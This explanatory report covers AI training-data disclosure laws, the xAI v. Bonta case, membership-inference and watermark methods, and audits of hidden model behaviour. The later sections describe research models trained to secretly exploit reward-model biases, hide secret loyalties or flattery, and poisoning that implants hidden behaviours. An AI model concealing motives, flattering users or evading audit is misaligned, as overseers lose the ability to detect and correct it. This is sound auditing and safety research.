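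xAI counts the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its cleaning methods as trade secrets. It gives the example of companies that train models on legal documents. Most might use court websites, but one might also find useful material on less obvious sites such as Justia. That company has an advantage until its rivals learn about the source and copy the data. xAI adds that its choices about mixing public and non-public sources, or text, images and audio, would be extremely valuable to competitors. Consumers, it argues, care about how well a model performs and can learn that from test results.

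California responds that the summaries contain factual information about a product and help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers add that a general account is enough to comply, and that xAI has not named any particular secret the law would expose. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

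On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than political speech. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful judgement from such information. Someone who wants to ask a model about medicine, for example, might check whether its developer used medical data. Bernal also thought the list of topics made the law clear enough, and noted that xAI called the word "dataset" undefined but used it without difficulty in the same complaint.

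His ruling was preliminary. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, though not a likelihood. He also found that later evidence might show the summaries to be of limited use to consumers.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, but its reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on the First Amendment could threaten AI disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University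 argues for the opposite outcome. It wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

xAI's own filing undermines its claim that the summaries are useless to consumers. The company argues that a model is only as good as its data and that unusual sources make it respond in unique ways. If that's true, a careful customer has good reason to ask about the sources.

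California's argument has a problem too, because a summary general enough to protect trade secrets may be too general to explain a bias. OpenAI's Californian disclosure describes its systems together and names only broad categories of data, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader could not use it to explain why one OpenAI model behaves differently from another.

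The data mixture, filtering rules and rewards would help most in tracing behaviour. Competitors would find these details useful for the same reason, so developers have the strongest case for keeping them secret. Giving auditors confidential access would avoid much of this conflict. Courts already use a similar arrangement. In a copyright case against OpenAI, for example, a court issued an order that protects the company's training data from public disclosure.

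### Copyright and security

Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about their training data. Authors could use a list of the books in a training set to find out whether they have grounds to sue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case over books. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such litigation has encouraged developers to be opaque about both what their datasets contain and how they made them. A company that has used material lawfully might still prefer to keep quiet, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner.

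This motive conflicts with the EU law, which exists partly to help copyright holders find out whether developers used their work. Neither law gives them a definite answer. An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing could at best learn a dataset's name and when the company collected it, and would then have to search the dataset, if it is public.

Security is a more limited reason for secrecy. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to implant a hidden behaviour in the models they trained. An attacker who knew which small websites a developer collects, and which of them it repeats many times during training, would know where to put such documents. This is a reason to withhold some details about future data collection, but a weaker reason to withhold the sources of a finished model. An attacker can't change data already used in training, although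 the next model may use the same sources. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching the data for poisoned documents that the developer missed.

### Contents without reasons

Orr also argues that current laws require developers to disclose the wrong information. People can know what is in a dataset without knowing why the developer included it or how they could challenge the decision. Orr therefore expects that more detailed lists alone would not make companies accountable.

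His main example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Research on other crawlers has found that such methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary that lists "publicly available internet data" can be accurate without revealing which pages the crawler favoured.

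Orr adds that people build datasets through repeated, improvised decisions but document them afterwards as if they had followed a tidy plan, so readers can't see what else the developers could have done. The Apertus 1.5 documentation, by contrast, describes the team's rejected filter for website owners' refusals and how much data each option would have discarded, so a critic can argue that the team should have chosen differently.

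California's law does require developers to explain how their datasets further the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data. A vague answer can technically satisfy both requirements, so Orr's criticism applies more to what companies have published than to the wording of the law. The contents of a dataset also matter more to some people than he suggests. An author who wants to know whether a company copied a book needs to know whether the book is in the dataset, whatever the company's reasons.

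A developer's reasons for a training choice help in tracing a model's behaviour, but they can't replace evidence of the choice's effects. OpenAI had a sensible reason for rewarding responses that users liked, but nobody could have predicted from that reason how much the model would flatter people. A record of the reason would still have helped investigators afterwards by showing which behaviours OpenAI was trying to change and which it had not thought to test.

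### What full disclosure looks like

A few developers publish the data itself. Mozilla points to Switzerland, where a public consortium trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The developers also published how the data mixture changed during training, the rewards, and an account of the failed runs. Other open projects, including Pleias in France, did well in the Dublin group's grading, but the grades cover only what the European form asks for. Apertus 1.5 got a B+ for transparency, below its predecessor's A, although its developers disclosed far more about its training than the form requires.

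A developer that wants to publish all its training data can train only on datasets it has the right to redistribute. Otherwise, the published data will have a gap. The developers of the German and English model mentioned earlier left a small gap for one commercially licensed corpus. A company that depends on licensed archives or its users' conversations would have a much larger one.

The main benefit of openness is that outsiders can find errors the developers missed, as Tang and colleagues did with the seeds of the PolyPythia models. If the models had been closed, the incorrect description would probably have remained.

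Even small omissions can prevent an analysis. Tülu 3's preference data is public, but without a record of which model wrote each response, Blank and colleagues couldn't repeat the calculation they had made for Olmo 3. Neither California's law nor the European form requires developers to provide such a record.

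## What can outsiders find out about a model's training data?

Outsiders can look for traces of training data in the model itself. Sometimes the evidence is overwhelming, as when a model reproduces a whole book. If the model saw a document only once, the evidence is usually too weak to support a claim that the model was trained on it.

What outsiders can find out depends on their access to the model. A customer of a paid product may see only the model's responses. Anyone who downloads the weights can also calculate the probability the model gives to each token of a text, and some paid interfaces provide these probabilities. Outsiders need the developer's help for the most thorough checks.

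### Recovering memorised text

The right prompt can sometimes make a model reproduce a passage it has memorised. Researchers call this extraction, and it requires only the model's responses. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how researchers recovered an entire Harry Potter book of more than 300 pages, nearly word for word, from Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

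Short matches are much weaker evidence, because a model can write "two cups on the table" without having memorised any particular novel. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (about 37 words), and the prompt must not reveal the text.

Cooper argues that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuned models, breaks both rules. It reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. But it counted matches of only five words, pooled them from 100 responses per excerpt, and used prompts that summarised each excerpt in detail. It also did not compare its results with text the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. People involved in copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing the paper as evidence.

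Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches can be. When they gave the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text.

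Their remedy is to compare a suspect passage with similar passages that cannot have been in the training data:

p = (1 + number of comparison passages the model finds at least as likely) / (1 + number of comparison passages)

If a model assigns the suspect passage a higher probability than each of 999 comparison passages, p is 0.001. This is good evidence of memorisation, provided that the comparison passages are similar to the suspect passage and were not in the training data.

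Failing to extract a text from a model is only weak evidence that the text wasn't in its training data. Models don't memorise most of what they train on, and they can memorise passages they would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues found that, for some books, a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage was enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. This is equivalent to giving each token a probability of about 29%. Outsiders can detect such memorisation if they have access to the token probabilities, but they could never collect enough responses to detect it from those alone.

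Extracting a text from a model doesn't show where the developer got it. It might have come from a licensed archive, a pirated copy or quotations on other websites. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model could still complete some passages after researchers had removed exact copies from its training data. Cooper and colleagues count near-copies as training data too, so by their definition extraction proves that the training data contained the content in some form.

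### Testing for a single document

Membership inference tests whether an item was in a model's training data. Most versions need token probabilities. In the simplest version, the tester flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen threshold, because training on a text lowers the model's loss on it.

This causes many false accusations, because some texts are easy for every model, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. A standard legal notice can have a low loss even if that particular copy was never in the training data. A better test compares the model with a reference model that did not train on the text:

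score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

Suppose a legal notice has a loss of 1.0 under both models, while an unusual poem has a loss of 4.0 under the reference model and 3.6 under the tested one. The notice scores 0 and the poem scores 0.4, so the poem is more suspicious despite its higher loss.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a stronger version called the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without it, and then calculates

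ratio = probability of the observed loss if the document was in training / probability if it was not

Carlini and colleagues also argued that such tests should be judged by how many training documents they can identify while rarely flagging a document that wasn't used in training, not by their average accuracy.

### Tests that detected dates

Early tests for whether a text was in a language model's training data seemed to work well, partly because of how researchers chose the texts. One popular collection, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones, so a test could score well by distinguishing newer articles from older ones.

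Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that classifiers could pick out training documents in test collections without looking at the model. On WikiMIA, the best published test caught 43.2% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. A classifier that only counted words caught 94.7%, and a program that only looked for dates caught 52.3%. Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight collections they examined, including some whose creators had tried to remove differences between the training documents and the others.

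In a similar check, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) applied a well-known membership test to two sets of Wikipedia text, one newer than the other. The test separated the two sets, although the model had trained on neither.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by taking a checkpoint from the middle of a training run and comparing texts the model had already been trained on with texts that came later in the run. The two groups were alike because the developer had shuffled the data. Wang and colleagues ran six published tests on Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, and none could tell the two groups apart significantly better than chance.

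### What the strongest tests achieve

Those six tests did not use specially trained reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried LiRA, which does, at a much larger scale than before, training more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights each (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a test gives a random training document a higher score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

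LiRA, a method for testing whether a particular document was in a model's training data, did better than chance, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under typical training conditions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Documents were easier to detect when they were repeated in training, and the AUC reached 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights that trained on the same data ten times.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the model would reproduce the documents that LiRA detected. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, 713 had been in the training data. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A document can therefore leave a detectable trace even if the model will practically never repeat it.

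Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the test under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, using the developer's own checkpoint, data order and settings. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The reference was the developer's released model, which had not trained on the inserted documents at this stage. The two models had seen the same data in the same order except at the inserted positions.

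Even with this reference model, a single document was hard to detect. For 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once, the AUC was 0.767. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document's loss raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6%.

Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a threshold set specifically for posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test caught 52% of them. It caught 6% of scientific papers that appeared in training once and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though these two estimates are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

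### How often is a flag right?

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations if few of the documents were in the training data. Suppose a company tests 10,000 documents, and the model trained on 500 of them. The test catches 10% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500:

| | Trained on | Not trained on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
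| Flagged | 50 | 95 | 145 |

Only 50 of the 145 flags are correct, or about a third. If the model had trained on half of the documents, the same test would produce 500 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 91% would be correct. An outsider usually doesn't know what share of the documents the model trained on.

At the 3.8% detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, the test would produce 19 correct flags in the first case, and only one flag in six would be correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also reports that the share of flags that are correct falls from nearly 100% to much lower levels under realistic conditions, although LiRA's scores remain useful for ranking documents.

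### Can a membership test prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks, which test whether a document was in a model's training data, cannot provide convincing evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. To prove that a model trained on a document, the accuser must show that the test would probably have given a different result if the developer had left the document out. Outsiders can't retrain the model without the document because they have neither the training data nor the recipe, so they can't calculate the test's false-positive rate for that document.

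Comparing a model's results on a document with its results on other documents doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. Newer documents differ in style and subject, as those in the WikiMIA benchmark do. An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but publishing a book changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might have chosen "Leo Osborne" instead. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because Wikipedia has articles about him.

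Cooper and colleagues can only try to find good matches for their comparison passages, so this argument applies to those passages too. But it matters less for long extracts. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as evidence because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance.

### Planting marker texts

Data owners can avoid the problem by planting a canary, a random marker text, before they publish. A news site might pick one of 1,000 random strings and hide it in the code of its articles, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. Later, the site calculates a model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model never saw the chosen string, it has no reason to favour it over the other 999. The false-positive rate is therefore at most

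k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the number of top ranks that count as a detection. If the site accuses the developer only when its string ranks in the top 10, the rate is at most 10 / 1,000, or 1%. This works without any knowledge of the training data or recipe, provided that the site really chose the string at random and that it did not influence other pages.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) shows that a large model can remember long random-looking codes from its training data. The researchers tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on codes that happened to be in its public training data. One type of code could be detected with very high confidence (10 standard deviations) after appearing only 12 times.

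Text may need to be repeated far more often in a smaller model's training data before outsiders can detect it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented sentences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could detect long sentences repeated many times, with an AUC of 0.75. Deduplication before training might remove identical copies, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the copies slightly, but acknowledges that a determined developer could still find and remove them.

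Newer markers are less conspicuous. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes making several reworded versions of a dataset, each with its own hidden statistical pattern. The owner publishes one version and later checks whether a model assigns it a higher probability than the private versions.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) used only a model's responses to detect whether it had been trained on a marked dataset. They chose 250 pairs of common words at random and edited a dataset so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. After fine-tuning a model on the dataset, they collected 20,000 responses and checked whether the chosen pairs appeared together more often than other pairs. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, they detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 36 for the best alternative that also used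 only responses.

Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models with up to 9 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the pattern would still appear if the dataset were a tiny part of pre-training. Owners also have to plant any marker before the developer collects the data, so markers can't help an author whose book has been online for years.

### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence about many documents can add up to strong evidence about a collection. Suppose an auditor has pairs of similar documents, one possibly in the training data and one certainly not. If d is the average difference in score divided by the spread of the differences, an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level requires about

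number of pairs = (2.49 / d)²

Banaei and colleagues measured a d of 0.71 with their best reference, which gives 12.3, or 13 pairs after rounding up. The number depends heavily on how similar the reference model is to the tested one:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, but in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
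| Same recipe, data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

If a model's developer publishes checkpoints, an auditor could use the first kind of reference. For most commercial models, none of the three kinds is available.

The choice of comparison documents matters just as much. Training on some scientific papers reduced the model's prediction loss by 0.042 per token on other papers it had never seen. Training on a particular paper reduced the loss on that paper by only a further 0.023. An auditor who compared scientific papers with, say, cookery articles could therefore mistake the model's familiarity with the subject for proof that the developer had used those papers, and testing more papers would not correct the error.

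*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three ways of checking whether a collection of data was used to train a model. Across 25 models with up to 27 billion weights, only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

The method from *LLM Dataset Inference* combines several membership scores for a suspect collection and compares them with scores for a collection the model has not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when the two collections were closely matched. But it wrongly concluded that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two standard tests, MMLU and DROP, probably because different parts of the same test vary in difficulty or style. It also failed to detect a set of medical questions in the training data of all seven medical models.

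Matched, unseen text is often hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating it with another model. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with only 2,000 documents per collection, the generated text was easy to distinguish from real text, and 12 of 32 results were correct. With generators trained on much larger collections, 23 were correct.

The third method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model an example from a collection helps it predict another from the same collection. An example should help less if the model was already trained on the collection. CoDeC can reveal broad differences between models, but it gave similar scores to the parts of a collection that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

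Some methods for testing whether a collection of text was in a model's training data need token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that needs only the model's responses. In one setting it produced no false positives, but it missed 31.8% of the collections that were in the training data.

### Contaminated benchmarks

Memorised answers can inflate a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing real software bugs, had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), there were two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which can lower them.

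Outsiders have more trouble establishing contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues used three methods to test small models from Google, Alibaba and Meta for signs of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method from *LLM Dataset Inference* flagged every model family except Google's Gemma 3. But the companies have not fully disclosed their data, so outsiders cannot check these results. Training on GSM8K can also be legitimate, because it has a section meant for training, which OLMo 2's developers openly used. The harm comes from training on the questions used for scoring, and none of the three methods could reliably show which section a model had seen.

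### Does one model derive from another?

A developer may build a model from someone else's without saying so, but anyone who has both sets of weights can compare them. Two large tables of weights that started from different random numbers should be almost unrelated. If each has a million weights, their cosine similarity (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical directions) would typically be about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's similarity to the original stays close to 1.

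A developer could try to hide the connection by reordering the units inside a network, which changes the position of the weights but not the model's behaviour. A good test must therefore match up the units first or use measurements that don't depend on their order.

Two models trained separately can have similar weights if their training began with the same random numbers, so similarity doesn't always mean that someone copied a finished model. Some of the PolyPythia models began with the same numbers, and a test that relied on independent starting points could have wrongly identified one as derived from another.

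Investigators who can see only a model's responses or token probabilities can look for traces of the suspected parent model's training data. Banaei and colleagues put their model and the reference model through the developer's full post-training, and on average 89% of the effect of the inserted documents remained. A fine-tuned model can therefore inherit evidence of its parent's pre-training.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses such traces to test whether one model was derived from another. Developers shuffle their training data at random, and later examples often leave stronger traces than earlier ones. If the probabilities a suspect model assigns to those examples follow the order of the parent model's training run, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test requires knowing that order, which few developers publish.

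Comparing two models' weights cannot reveal every connection between them. A model trained on another model's responses, as Apertus 1.5 partly was, can pick up that model's behaviour without copying its weights.

### Checking a developer's claims

If a developer cooperated, an auditor could directly check the developer's account of its training data. The developer could start by publishing a commitment, a short code calculated from the whole dataset. Changing even one letter would produce a different code, so the developer couldn't secretly alter the dataset afterwards. If the developer arranged the codes for individual documents in a tree, it could prove that one of a billion documents was in the dataset by revealing about 30 codes, without showing the other documents.

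A commitment is easy to make, but it proves only that the list has not changed. The developer might have trained the model on different or additional data, either deliberately or by mistake. For example, a commitment to the intended dataset would not have revealed that the Apertus team's discarded run was missing several collections.

Checkpoint replay tests whether a model was trained on the data its developer claims. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, trains it on the data that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows that outsiders can rebuild part of a real training run if the developer publishes enough. The experiment required the weights, the internal state of the training program, the data, its exact order and the settings.

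That stage had 24 intervals between checkpoints, so replaying one would take about 4% of the computing used for the stage. But if the developer had lied about only one interval, an auditor who replayed five at random would have a 21% chance of finding it (5/24). Checking everything would take as much computing as the original training.

Rounding errors will usually keep a replay from exactly matching the original training run, unless the developer accepted the slower training that exact repeatability requires. If the auditor accepts small differences, the developer might hide small changes to the data among them. A developer that didn't save the necessary checkpoints and data order can't offer a replay at all.

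Auditors could also test saved checkpoints for particular documents without retraining, which would take less computation. When Banaei and colleagues compared checkpoints from their two runs, the difference for a document stayed near zero until the model trained on it, then jumped and gradually faded. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Intermediate checkpoints can therefore contain evidence that has largely disappeared from the released model, though an auditor would need a good reference for comparison to detect it.

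In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a committed dataset and recipe produced a particular model without revealing the data. The proof has to cover the training calculations. By a standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 1 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations. Producing a proof takes much more computing than the calculations themselves, so the method is impractical for large models.

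Even a perfect proof would depend on what the developer had committed to. It could show that a file labelled "licensed news articles" went into training, but not that the label was accurate, that the licences were valid, or that people rather than another model wrote the articles.

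## Can examining the finished model make up for a missing training history?

An auditor who can't reconstruct a model's training history can study the model itself instead. Anyone with the weights can record the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text. If auditors could interpret these values, they might find a hidden behaviour without knowing which data or reward caused it.

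Researchers usually test this idea by deliberately training a behaviour into a model and checking whether an auditor can find it. Auditors find some of these behaviours and miss many others. Their success depends on how the researchers trained the model, so the training history still matters.

### Three ways to read activations

Feature analysis usually relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large collection of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

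h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength. Training the autoencoder pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, and researchers name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. One feature might respond to chocolate in recipes, for example. The collection of features can lack concepts that were rare in the autoencoder's training text. Barez and colleagues also list instability between random seeds as a known problem with the method.

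In model comparison, or model diffing, researchers run the same text through versions of a model from before and after a training stage, then subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged this difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They converted the average into related words, and added a scaled-up copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking then gave a cake recipe. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific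 details.

Activation translation uses a language model to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and later versions of such models are known as activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no questions. They train two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

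variance explained = 1 − average squared error / variance of the activations

A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, and the translations often contain invented details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from the prompt, which didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

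A rhyming experiment also suggests that the translations reflect something the model uses. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the translation of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the translation to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This led the model to rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

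### Looking for a hidden motive

Reward models score a model's responses during reinforcement learning. In 2025 Marks and colleagues designed an auditing game around a model trained to secretly favour whatever it expected reward models to score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. This version was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. To win, an auditor has to discover the motive that connects them.

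Training data seems to have been essential to the teams' early successes in the original game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes those successes to inspecting the model's features, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the data that had caused it. When Bricken and colleagues later replaced the teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the study. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way of searching the data.

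Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this help by training both the autoencoder and the translator on generic text. Without access to the model's training data, agents with the translator found the motive in 12–15% of audits, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. So an auditor can sometimes identify a model's motive without seeing its training data, but usually fails. Repeating the audit helps, but the auditor still has to work out which answer is right. If ten audits each had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one was right would be 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

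The successful audits also benefited from earlier research on the same model. The team applied the translator to a layer just before the middle of the network, where other researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Translators for a later layer often produced descriptions of particular habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

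Agents that could search only the pre-training data, which contained the documents about the Oxford study, did better than agents that could search the data from every stage. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from post-training, so they mostly searched the post-training data when they could. Those with only the pre-training data often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once. The translator raised the success rate of agents with all the data, but didn't help those with only the pre-training data.

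### AuditBench

Testing a single model with a single motive is narrow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. The team chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into a model in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. The models often revealed the trained behaviour when asked, so the team then trained each of them not to, using a milder and a stricter method.

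The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, had no access to the training data. It could chat with each model and use one additional kind of tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
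| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adding a vector for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations, but they require control over the prompt format, which a paid interface may not allow. The rates are also generous because they allow ten guesses. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

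The agent's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less with models trained on conversations. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but made almost no difference for the corresponding conversation-trained models. Tools that helped the agent audit easy models often made it worse at auditing harder ones.

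Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. A tool that does well in its own test may therefore add little to an actual investigation.

### The Model Organism Lottery

A model organism is a model in which researchers have deliberately implanted a behaviour. Tests on model organisms are informative only if these models resemble ones that picked up a behaviour by accident. To examine this, Szablewski and colleagues implanted the same behaviours in different ways and measured how easily tools could find them.

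They trained three harmless behaviours into small versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion weights each: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven methods. Six fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. The seventh works the behaviour into the data for OLMo 2's original preference training and reruns that stage, which is closer to how a real developer might introduce a behaviour by mistake.

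This produced 61 models, including some repeats. The team also trained 96 student models on conversations written by other models that showed the behaviours. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, to prevent subliminal learning.

More frequent behaviours are easier to detect, so the team adjusted the training until the seven versions showed the behaviour about equally often. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version with altered preference training. The behaviours rarely appeared in unrelated conversations, and an AI investigator that read ordinary responses could seldom identify them. The team left the document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison because the investigator had some success with the OLMo ones.

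The researchers then compared each model with its predecessor using four tools. These were activation oracles, the steering method that Minder and colleagues had used, and two "lenses" that convert activations into related words. One of these, the Jacobian lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. With activation oracles, an investigator that didn't know the behaviours identified them at these average rates:

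| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Altered preference training only | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The models with altered preference training were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour and base model. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easier or harder to read across behaviours, tools and base models.

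The team also trained a second set of submarine models on synthetic data instead of examples from existing datasets. These models mentioned submarines as often as the first set but were consistently harder to read. The order of the training data made little difference, although the team tested this only for the cake behaviour, which was hard to read in most versions.

Minder and colleagues reported that mixing unrelated data into fine-tuning mostly removed the readable traces. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm this as a general rule. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two cases and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

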